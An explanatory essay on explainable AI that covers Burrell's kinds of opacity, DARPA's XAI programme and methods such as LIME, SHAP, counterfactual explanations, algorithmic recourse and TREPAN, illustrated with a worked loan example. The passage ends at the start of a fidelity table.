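# Explainable AI's two aims: making models understandable to the public and reducing the opacity of complex models

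## Three kinds of opacity and the two that explainable AI addresses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that help people understand how AI systems reach their outputs. Most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer derives the rule for a decision from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Lenders use machine learning to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and email services use it to catch spam. The people these systems evaluate often cannot tell why they got their results. Sometimes the engineers cannot tell either, though for a different reason, and XAI addresses both problems.

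In *How the machine thinks* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, the person lacks the technical skill to read it, or it is too complex for anyone to follow. Researchers usually credit XAI with addressing the last two. These two call for different approaches, and some idea of what such a system contains makes it easier to see why.

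### Models, features, weights and training

A *model* is a formula that turns inputs into an output. Its inputs are *features*, such as an applicant's income or the presence of a certain word in an email. A *weight* is a number in the formula that fixes how far, and in which direction, a feature moves the result. The plainest kind of model just adds up:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature, each w is the weight on that feature, and b is a constant. In a spam filter, x might be 1 when a word occurs in the email and 0 when it does not. An email whose score passes a threshold goes to the spam folder.

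*Training* is the procedure that finds the weights. Typically, the computer starts with random weights, compares the model's outputs with the correct answers for a large set of labelled examples, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the features, the form of the formula and the examples, but not the weights. They can understand every line of the training program without knowing what weights it will produce.

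A *neural network* chains many such sums. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total and passes the result to further units. The units between the features and the final output are called *hidden units*. Each feature affects the output through many routes and is combined with other features along the way, so no single weight measures its contribution.

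### Burrell's three kinds and her remedies

A system is opaque, in Burrell's sense, to someone who receives its output but cannot tell how or why the system produced it. Often the person does not know all the inputs either. Opacity therefore depends on the person, so the same credit score may be opaque to a customer and clear to the bank's statistician.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds how a system works to protect a trade secret or hide something. Sometimes the reason is a respectable one. Publishing a spam filter, for example, would show spammers how to get past it. Burrell's remedy is disclosure or, where publication would do harm, a confidential inspection by a trusted auditor.

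Opacity from technical illiteracy remains after disclosure because reading code is a specialist skill. An applicant who downloads the full source code of a credit-scoring system will usually learn little from it. Burrell proposed educating more of the public about how such systems work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which applies Burrell's scheme to AI governance, also places some of this opacity inside institutions, where reviewers may lack the specialist knowledge needed for a review.

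Opacity from complexity affects experts as well. Machine learning adjusts a very large number of parameters at once, and the resulting calculation need not resemble how a person would think. Burrell described a mismatch between this kind of mathematics and "human-scale reasoning", and she saw several ways to respond. Engineers can build simpler models, for example by dropping features that matter little, which would make the calculations easier to follow. Two other responses don't require an explanation of the model. Auditors can test whether a system's results discriminate against some group without asking why a particular person got a particular result, and in some areas institutions can decide not to use machine learning.

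A remedy for one kind of opacity may therefore do nothing for another. Publishing code does not help a layperson who cannot read it, and a course in statistics will not help anyone understand a calculation that even statisticians cannot follow.

### The digit recogniser and the spam filter

Burrell illustrated opacity from complexity with two small programs that she could run and alter herself. One is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Its inputs are the pixels of a small image, which feed into 25 hidden units and then ten outputs, one for each digit. Each hidden unit has a weight for every pixel, so its weights can be shown as a greyscale picture of the same shape as the input. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from a 9 would mention a closed loop, a horizontal bar or a slanting stroke. The 25 pictures show no such shapes, only patches of light and dark without any evident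 pattern, yet together these weights are enough to sort the digits.

Retraining the same network from a new random start gives different weights, and so different pictures. Some of that difference is only in the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the outputs exactly the same, so any one solution exists in 25! (about 1.6 × 10²⁵) equivalent orders. But training can also settle on weights that differ in substance and do the job about equally well. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of learning from the opacity of predictions, which gave rise to XAI, and names sensitive dependence on initial conditions as one cause of the opacity of learning. Explaining why a given network outputs 7 for a given image does not explain why training produced that network rather than another.

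The digit example is limited evidence because it covers only one tiny network, drawn in one way. The 25 pictures show no strokes, but a readable description could still exist at some other level.

The other program is a spam filter that scores an email by adding up the weights of its words, drawn from a list of 1,899. Anyone can print the whole list and sort it by weight. The word "our" has a weight of 0.50, a strong push towards spam, while "Nigeria" has a weight of about zero, so its presence hardly changes the score. Burrell tested the filter on a familiar kind of scam email, in which a stranger asks for help with a large sum of money. People recognise such a message by its story. The filter also classed it as spam, but when she deleted the references to money and the word "please", it classed the email as legitimate, because each deletion subtracted a weight and the total fell below the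 threshold.

A reader can see every weight in a spam filter and still lack what they would ordinarily call a reason for its decision. Removing certain words from a blocked email can show that it gets through without them, which is easy to understand, but this doesn't show how the remaining words affect the decision.

Gmail attaches a one-line reason to messages in the spam folder, for instance that a message resembles others its filters have caught. Burrell judged that a single sentence like this, or a short list of the most heavily weighted words, gives the reader an understanding that is incomplete at best and falsely reassuring at worst. She based this judgment on how filters calculate and ran no experiment with Gmail's users, so it doesn't show what readers learn from the explanation.

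### Faithful, comprehensible and plausible

Burrell objects that the short reason leaves out or misdescribes what the filter does, and that readers come away believing they understand the filter. We need three terms to separate these problems. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model computes. It is *comprehensible* if its intended reader can understand it and use it correctly, which we can only find out by testing. It is *plausible* if its reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

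For the spam filter, a printout of all 1,899 weights is a faithful explanation but useless to most readers. The explanation "This email is spam because it mentions Nigeria" is easy to follow and quite convincing, but it is false because the weight on that word is about zero.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on models that process language, describes a more elaborate case. Developers train a second program on explanations written by people, and it then produces a sentence explaining each output of the first. These sentences may read very well, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they describe the first program's calculation. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all, because legal consequences can depend on an explanation's faithfulness.

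XAI has two aims. It seeks explanations that a layperson can understand, and explanations of complex models that are faithful to those models. A layperson here is someone without training in machine learning, and is often the person a decision is about. One explanation may not be able to meet both aims, because a full account of a complex model is long and a layperson has limited time and patience. But the layperson seldom needs the full account. A true statement about one email or one loan might be enough, provided that the reader does not mistake it for an explanation of the whole model.

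### How explanation took the place of education

Later authors, not Burrell, proposed automatic explanations for people who lack technical skill. Besold and Uckelman (2018) do so most openly, in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They restate Burrell's three roots of opacity and set secrecy aside as hard to solve and in some cases not worth solving. They grant that opacity from technical illiteracy and opacity from complexity are very different in nature, but say they "can both be addressed" by giving decision systems the capacity to explain.

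Besold and Uckelman offer little argument for this where they state it. The limited support for it comes from their general account of explanation, in which a reason counts as an explanation only relative to the person asking. The reason must be at least approximately true, be relevant to the purpose of the question, and enable the asker to act in a more informed way. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be the reason why a bank refused a loan, but it explains nothing to the applicant. They also accept that, as a consequence, no single answer is guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone, which is awkward for designers.

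They arrive at four conditions for explanations of AI systems. An explanation must communicate effectively with its user, be accurate enough, be truthful enough, and leave the user feeling that the search for an explanation is over. Together these conditions require full comprehensibility, partial faithfulness, and something close to plausibility. The model for this compromise is a doctor who gives a patient an incomplete explanation because the biology is too complicated or the details would only cause worry. They call how much truth is enough a question of great importance but leave it for another occasion, even though whether one explanation can serve both aims depends largely on the answer.

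Besold and Uckelman are also less hopeful in their survey of existing methods than in their claim. One popular strategy was to explain a complex model through a simpler imitation, such as a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions). The imitation is usually easier to understand but less faithful to the original. They observe that even these simplified versions very often look technical and require a good deal of expertise, so such methods had still not reached the layperson.

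Giving people explanations instead of education leaves them dependent on whoever designed the explanations. Someone who has learned what a weight is can question any system, including the explanation its owner supplies. But an applicant who has just been refused a mortgage has no time to take a course, and general education would not reveal which features counted in their case. Education and explanation therefore seem complementary, though XAI research has mostly focused on explanation.

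A similar substitution occurs in law. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, matched each of Burrell's barriers to the General Data Protection Regulation, the data law that the European Parliament had adopted that April. Article 13, on the information that people must receive, reduces concealment, although they found it unclear whether companies would have to disclose their algorithms or training data. Article 12 requires communication in a "concise, intelligible and easily accessible form", and they read it as an attempt to solve the problem of technical literacy. The regulation therefore uses plain writing in place of Burrell's remedy, education. They cited no article for complexity and left it as a challenge for the people who select and design algorithms.

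Goodman and Flaxman set aside technical fluency when they ask what an adequate explanation would contain. They suggest that it would at least explain how features relate to predictions, so that one could answer questions such as whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. They rate linear models, which add up the effects of their inputs, as easy to interpret and neural networks as perhaps the hardest. Burrell's spam filter is easy to interpret by that standard, but her trouble with it suggests that people who receive a model's decisions may still find no reason they would recognise, even when a statistician can easily interpret the model.

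Other authors use only the third of Burrell's kinds of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, renames it "cognitive mismatch" and considers only this kind when discussing clinicians and patients. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a systematic review, also uses only this sense. It describes XAI as an effort to make models that are opaque in this way "more interpretable for humans", a phrase that covers both engineers and loan applicants.

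### Whom DARPA's programme was for

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, launched a four-year programme called Explainable AI in May 2017. Its stated goals included both aims. According to its web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme would develop techniques that produce more explainable models while keeping their accuracy high, and that enable human users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

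The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), defines these users as end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. Its examples are an intelligence analyst, who has to know why an algorithm flagged some activity for investigation, and a test operator, who has to decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. The web page refers to "future warfighters". Such people may know no more about machine learning than a loan applicant does. But unlike the applicant, who encounters the system once and is the subject of its decision, they work with the system repeatedly, know the subject matter, and can be trained by their employer.

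The call sketched three routes to an explainable model:

- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a component that generates explanations.
- Interpretable models are simpler or more structured from the start.
- Model induction treats any existing model as a black box, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers an approximate model that people can read.

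All three rested on the assumption that accuracy and explainability are inherently in tension, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) showed prospective bidders a graph of this tension labeled "notional", meaning that it depicted an expectation rather than measurements. Under model induction, DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such an explanation could completely satisfy an analyst and still be wrong about the system.

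The programme's own tests would probably have caught this only in part. Gunning planned to measure users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on a task, whether they trusted the system appropriately and, for extra credit, whether they could correct its errors. Ratings of clarity and usefulness measure plausibility. Asking users to predict what the system will do next comes much closer to testing comprehension, and correct predictions are indirect evidence that the explanation was roughly accurate. None of these measures directly compares the explanation with the model's calculation. The emphasis on users was deliberate. In 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps users, so measuring it requires experiments with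 people.

The research teams ran such experiments with about 12,700 participants, according to 2021 slides by Matt Turek, who later managed the programme. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for them to help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The preference alone is not evidence that people understand the explanations.

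Turek sorts the people who need explanations into developers, end users or service members, and policymakers or regulators, and does not list the general public. Many of the participants were probably members of the public, since 10,800 of them took part unsupervised through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. But the plan Gunning presented in 2016 was for "surrogate users" to do an analyst's or operator's job with the system, deciding which recommendations were false alarms or when to send a drone on another mission.

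## Methods that explain a single decision

An applicant turned down by a bank usually wants an explanation of that decision, not of the bank's whole model. Three methods explain single decisions. LIME and SHAP produce *feature scores*, numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to one output. A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change. As with the model induction in DARPA's call for proposals, all three use a program that alters the model's inputs and compares the outputs.

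*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies in which end users evaluated explanations. SHAP appeared in 33 of them and LIME in 30. Counterfactual explanations were far less common, although courts have since taken an interest in them.

The people with a stake in a loan-scoring system need to know different things about it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, lists a teller who enters the data, a back-office employee who makes the decision, the developers, the examiners who check that the system obeys the law, and the applicant. The teller only needs to know what the inputs and the risk score mean, while a developer has to work out how the system computes the score from the inputs.

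### One refused loan

Suppose a model scores applicants on two features, income and debt, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 45. One applicant has a low income and a high debt. To see what each feature does, we can replace it with a reference value, for instance the average among the bank's customers. That gives four combinations:

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
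| Reference | Reference | 50 | Approve |
| Applicant's | Reference | 40 | Refuse |
| Reference | Applicant's | 44 | Refuse |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 20 | Refuse |

Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and high debt alone lowers it by 6. If the model simply added these effects, as Burrell's spam filter does with its words, the applicant would score 34. The actual score is 20, because the combination lowers it by another 14 points. Statisticians call this extra effect an *interaction*, and a complex model can contain many of them.

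### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave fairly simply near one case. LIME therefore fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the complex one, to that neighbourhood only. It has four steps:

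1. Describe the case as a set of on/off switches that a person would recognise. For an email, each switch is the presence of a word. For the loan, "on" can mean the applicant's own value and "off" the reference value.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by turning switches off at random, and run each copy through the complex model.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
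4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the recorded outputs. Its weights are the feature scores.

The fourth step chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model and π(z) is the closeness weight of an altered copy z. The term L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near the case:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

For each copy, L squares the gap between the two outputs and multiplies it by the closeness weight. A small L means the surrogate closely matches the model's outputs in that neighbourhood. Ω measures the surrogate's complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for anything longer.

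With only two features there is no need to sample, since the table lists every combination. Suppose that turning off a switch halves a copy's weight. The applicant's own case then counts fully, the two middle rows count half and the reference case counts a quarter. The best weighted sum is

score ≈ 56.2 − 19.3 (if income is low) − 15.3 (if debt is high)

and L is about 22. If Ω permits only one feature, the best surrogate keeps income and drops debt, and L rises to about 139. The explanation is shorter and the imitation is worse. L on its own would never favour the shorter version, because an extra feature cannot make the best fit worse. Ω on its own would accept any short surrogate, however inaccurate.

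Even for the same model and applicant, the scores also depend on how quickly the closeness weights fall off. The scores are −17 and −13 if all four rows count equally, but approach −24 and −20 if almost all the weight is on the rows nearest the applicant.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) saw LIME's dependence on the range it approximates as a reason to doubt that it suits laypeople. They compared it to pointing when a driver asks which way is north, which is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out northwards may double back. They also drew a wavy curve for a model with a single input and fitted straight lines around the same point, which sloped up or down depending on the range they covered. Someone using the most local line to reach a score of −10 would have picked an input for which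 the model's actual score was 91.5. A loan applicant probably would not know to ask about the range, though an expert might.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede part of this. They write that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this type. They suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits and showing the estimate to the user. The user would then have to understand what goodness of fit is. In the loan example, the surrogate above puts the applicant at 21.6 instead of 20, which is close, and the reference case at 56.2 instead of 50, which is less close.

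"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, considers explanations for different audiences. Machine-learning practitioners might be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while "laymen" might prefer a few weighted features. In the paper's main example, a doctor reads a model's diagnosis of flu. LIME highlights sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this with medical knowledge.

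Another example in the LIME paper is a program that classifies online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. People with no training in machine learning can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

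In both examples, readers can judge the explanation because they already know the subject. A loan applicant may not know what a sound lending decision looks like, and so has little to compare the scores with. To read the scores correctly, the applicant would also have to know what "off" stands for, that the scores hold only for similar cases, and that a feature missing from the list may still have affected the decision.

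### SHAP: an average over all orders

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method based on the Shapley value, which is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and a baseline output.

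The calculation starts from the baseline, in this example the score of 50, and brings in the applicant's real values one at a time. Two features can enter in two orders:

- If income enters first, the score goes from 50 to 40, a change of −10. Debt then takes it from 40 to 20, a change of −20.
- If debt enters first, the score goes from 50 to 44, a change of −6. Income then takes it from 44 to 20, a change of −24.

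The SHAP score for income is the average of −10 and −24, which is −17. For debt it is the average of −20 and −6, which is −13. They add up to −30, the change from 50 to 20.

The general formula for the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the average.

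Lundberg and Lee justify this average with a uniqueness theorem for explanations that are sums of feature scores. They require that the baseline and the scores add up exactly to the model's output, and that a missing feature scores zero. They also require consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Only the Shapley scores meet all three requirements. The theorem doesn't show that a sum describes the model well. The loan model is not a sum, so an explanation with only two scores has to include the 14-point interaction in one or both of them. SHAP gives half to each feature, so income's score is its own −10 plus −7 from the interaction.

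LIME and SHAP are closely related. LIME returns Shapley scores if it omits Ω and uses a particular set of weights that Lundberg and Lee derived in place of its closeness weights. These weights are infinite for the applicant's own case and for the full reference case, so the surrogate has to match both 20 and 50 exactly.

The baseline is also a choice. In the full definition, v(S) is the model's expected output given the known values of the features in S. This is hard to calculate, so programs often assume that the features are independent. The loan example simplifies further by replacing each missing feature with a single reference value, which matches the full definition only if the features are independent and the model is linear. A bank that averaged over its real customers could therefore report different scores for the same decision.

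#### What −17 does not mean

If the applicant had the reference income but the same high debt, the model's score would rise by 24 points, from 20 to 44. A reader who learns that income contributed −17 will probably expect a rise of only 17 points, to 37. Similarly, a reference debt alone would raise the score to 40, but a reader who relied on debt's contribution would expect 33.

The mistake does not affect the verdict here, since 37 and 44 are both below the pass mark of 45. If the pass mark were 42, the reader would wrongly conclude that a higher income could not get the application approved.

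So the scores are exact, but they measure something few applicants would think to ask about. The number −17 is faithful in the sense that it correctly describes an average over two orders, but it is not the effect of any change the applicant could make. This problem disappears for a model that only adds up its features, since each feature has the same effect in every order. The more a model relies on interactions, the less the scores reveal about the effects of individual changes.

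Lundberg and Lee refer to their audience only as "users". They hope for appropriate trust, ideas for improving the model, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. A developer is much better placed than an applicant to get the last two from a list of scores. An applicant would need to know what the baseline is and what one point represents, and would have to avoid treating the scores as a forecast. Reading the scores usually also takes some skill with charts. Peixoto and colleagues observe that SHAP results often appear as complex bar or summary plots, which may not translate well into speech or touch. Of the 79 studies they reviewed, only one included participants who reported any visual impairment.

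### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest different answer

Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation could help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of these requires describing the model's internal logic. In their example of a counterfactual explanation, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000.

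To find such statements, they reverse the usual training procedure. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. A counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example. It looks for a new input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The squared term penalises outputs that miss this target, and d penalises distance from the applicant's real situation. The search repeatedly adjusts x′ and increases λ, the importance of the target, until the output is close enough. It then starts again from other random points and keeps the best result. The remaining results can serve as alternative explanations.

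Everything depends on what counts as near. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the changes to all features, dividing each by the *median absolute deviation* of that feature, a measure of how widely its values usually spread. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also favours solutions that change only a few features, which makes for a short explanation.

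They tried the search on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, asking what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. An ordinary squared distance gave impossible values for race, such as 0.3 or −1.0, when the data recorded it as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search gave two of the five students grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, the results could be written as readable sentences such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". For both black students in the sample, the sentence also changed their race to white.

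That is good evidence that the network used race. But when a counterfactual doesn't mention race, it would be a mistake to infer that the network didn't use it, as the paper points out, because a counterfactual shows only some of the features that a decision depends on. The sentences for the white students did not mention race, although they came from the same network.

In the loan example, the squared term penalises scores above the target of 45 as well as below it. Restoring income alone gives 44, one point from the target, while restoring both features gives 50, five points away. If only the four combinations in the table were available, the search would therefore return 44, which is still a refusal. This problem mostly disappears when inputs can vary smoothly, because the search can then settle at about 45. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, avoid it by looking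 for the smallest change that alters the decision. Only one of the four combinations alters it, so the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if income and debt had both been at their reference values.

This statement is true of the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered case. It also shows that both changes are needed, which the SHAP scores obscure. Readers can understand it without knowing about baselines or averages over orders. But it leaves out nearly everything else, including how much each feature counted. It also doesn't show whether a somewhat smaller change to both would have been enough, since the table has no values in between.

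A layperson still has to understand that the statement assumes every other feature stays the same, that it describes the model on the day of the decision, and that it is one of several possible answers. People could easily miss these points, because a sentence about what would have secured a loan sounds like advice.

### From a changed feature to something a person can do

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that such advice depends on several easily overlooked assumptions. The most important is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action in the world.

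They imagine a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. The lender rejects an applicant and tells them to earn more. The applicant finds a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment to zero, and the lender rejects them again. Another applicant, given the same explanation, stays in their job and waits for a pay rise. By the time it arrives, their length of employment has also increased. The explanation described the model correctly both times, but the stated increase in income was too small for the first applicant and larger than the second needed. If the explanation didn't mention length of employment, the first applicant had no way of knowing that changing jobs was a risk.

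The distance measure raises a related problem. Scaling each feature by its spread in the data puts income and years in a job on a common scale, but that scale means nothing to the applicant. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same person different explanations. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be, which differs from person to person.

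Barocas and colleagues add that improving on a factor may not always raise an applicant's chances. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target ends up worse off. The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant has finished making the changes. The outcome is rarely a plain yes or no, so someone who follows the advice may qualify only for a loan at a high interest rate and never learn what would have secured a low one. The lender chooses which of these outcomes to explain, and may not choose in the applicant's interest.

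An explanation that gives only helpful advice can also mislead, even if it is accurate. If it lists the features that are easiest to change, an applicant may conclude that the refusal was due to things within their control, when it depended mostly on something they cannot change.

Wachter and colleagues, who invented the method, acknowledged that it treats features as independent. They gave two reasons: people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, where independence is a sensible assumption, and an accurate causal model is very hard to build, let alone explain to a layperson. They also suggested that a lender could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, even if the model was retrained. I find the first reason convincing for contesting a decision, but it does not help someone who wants to know what to do next.

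### Actionable recourse

Research on *algorithmic recourse*, some of which predates this criticism, aims to recommend only changes that a person can make. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within their control. The paper's program searches the permitted changes for the easiest one that secures approval, so it will not suggest becoming younger, giving up a doctorate or holding half a credit card.

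The result is a table, called a *flipset*, in which each row lists changes that would be enough on their own to reverse the decision. A hypothetical applicant could cut five credit cards to three, reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. If no permitted change would work, the program can prove it, and the applicant learns that effort would be wasted. The method covers only linear models, so it would not handle the interaction in the loan example. Ustun and colleagues also say that these actions do not reflect the main reasons for a decision, so a flipset could be very useful to someone and still leave them with no idea why the bank refused.

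Karimi and colleagues deal with side effects by adding a causal model, a set of equations for how a change in one feature affects others. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. Under an ordinary counterfactual, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach the threshold. The same reasoning could help the applicant in the loan example, where changing either feature alone is not enough, but a pay rise might be enough if it also goes towards paying off the debt.

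The drawback is that the advice now depends on two models, the lender's and the causal one. A recommendation can describe the lender's model perfectly and still fail because the causal model wrongly assumes that people save 30% of their salary. Karimi and colleagues assume that the causal equations are fully known and that no hidden factor affects several features, which a bank could rarely guarantee.

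Personal circumstances narrow the options further. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) simulated loan applicants who could change only some of four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Each recommendation had to secure approval and lead to a statistically realistic profile. An exact search found such a recommendation for 96% of applicants who could change all four features, 54% of those who could change two, and 22% of those who could change only one. A faster method found a change that secured approval for 84% of applicants who could change only one feature, but only about a quarter of its recommendations led to realistic profiles. The researchers drew the applicants' limits at random, so the percentages do not show how many real applicants would have no suitable option.

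Following a model's advice can also make the model less accurate. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which may raise a credit score without making anyone more likely to repay. If many applicants do this, the model's accuracy falls, the lender retrains it, and the advice stops working. They propose modelling how people will respond and looking for a model that stays the same when retrained on those responses. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, this reduced the incentive to manipulate features that have no effect on repayment. The analysis assumes a linear model, and the method goes well beyond explaining a past decision because it changes the lender's model.

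### Turning scores into prose

A table of feature scores is hard for a layperson to understand, but a language model can turn it into a paragraph. Usually, a method such as SHAP first calculates the scores. The language model then receives them with the names and values of the features, and is told who the reader is. It may also be able to answer follow-up questions.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) set out a design for systems of this kind, which they call Explanatory AI. In their example, a program recommends a medication dose and displays SHAP scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. They argue that clinicians want to know why the recommendation makes medical sense, which requires knowledge about the patient and about standards of care. They based the design on existing theory, fieldwork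 with six nursing staff in German home care and interviews with six AI experts, and illustrated it with five mock-up screens.

The design can work with or without feature scores. Without them, the language model can write a sensible medical case for the dose that has no connection to how the program arrived at it. Meske and colleagues favour "contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate", and they raise the question of how to keep such explanations faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* described the same danger for programs trained on human explanations, but current language models write far more convincingly.

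Supplying the scores helps, but the writing step can still add errors. For the refused loan, a language model might produce any of these sentences:

- "Your debt was the main reason." This reverses the ranking, since income scored −17 and debt −13.
- "A typical income would have added 17 points to your score." The number is copied correctly and the claim is false, because the model would have added 24.
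- "People on low incomes often struggle to repay large debts." This may well be true, but the scores contain nothing about why the model treats the combination so harshly.
- "Your income was too low." This is true as far as it goes, but an applicant who acts on it and reaches the reference income will score 44, and the bank will refuse again.

A simple program could catch the reversed ranking by comparing the text with the scores. It would accept the sentence about 17 points, because the number matches. The invented reason is even harder to detect, because there is no score to compare it with, and an applicant would probably find it the most satisfying sentence. Any error in the scores will also carry over into the prose, where it is less visible.

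A paragraph for a layperson has to be short, so leaving things out is not always an error. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, offer a reasonable test: a simplification must preserve the relationships that matter for its intended use. For this applicant, it must preserve the fact that income and debt both have to change. Zhu and colleagues also propose keeping one body of evidence and giving each audience its own view of it. A bank could then show its developers the four scores in the table and send the applicant one sentence, which an examiner could check against the table. The researchers have so far worked through this approach only on hypothetical cases.

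Writing that one sentence may not require a language model. In another test, on a model that predicts diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues automatically turned counterfactuals into sentences that gave only the changed values and the resulting score. Such sentences cannot answer follow-up questions or adapt to the reader, but they also cannot include reasons that nobody calculated.

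## Methods that simplify or take apart the whole model

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations each describe one decision and leave the model as complicated as before. That may be enough for an applicant, but a developer who wants to know how the model treats everybody, or an examiner who has to approve it, needs an explanation of the whole model. One option is to fit a readable model that imitates the original, and another is to use a readable model from the start. A newer approach, for neural networks, traces the calculations inside the network.

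### TREPAN: a decision tree grown from a network's answers

Whole-model imitation is much older than DARPA's programme. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, a program that describes a trained neural network with a decision tree. An ordinary tree-growing program learns from examples and their correct answers. TREPAN learns from the network's answers, including the wrong ones, because the tree has to describe the network:

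1. It runs every training example through the network and records the verdict.
2. It picks the branch where another question could do most to bring the tree into line with the network.
3. It looks for the question that best separates the network's verdicts on that branch. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach the branch, it invents more that fit the answers so far and runs them through the network too.
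4. It closes a branch once almost every case there gets the same verdict, and it stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

The priority of a branch in step 2 is

reach × (1 − agreement)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and agreement is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A branch that receives 40% of cases and gets 95% of them right has a priority of 0.02. One that receives only 10% but gets 70% right has a priority of 0.03, so TREPAN works on it first.

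TREPAN solves an old problem with decision trees by inventing new examples. Each question in a tree divides the examples further, so an ordinary program has very little data left for the questions near the bottom. TREPAN can create as many more examples as it needs and use the network to label them.

Craven and Shavlik measured *fidelity*, the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same verdict:

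| Task | Network correct | Tree correct | Tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|
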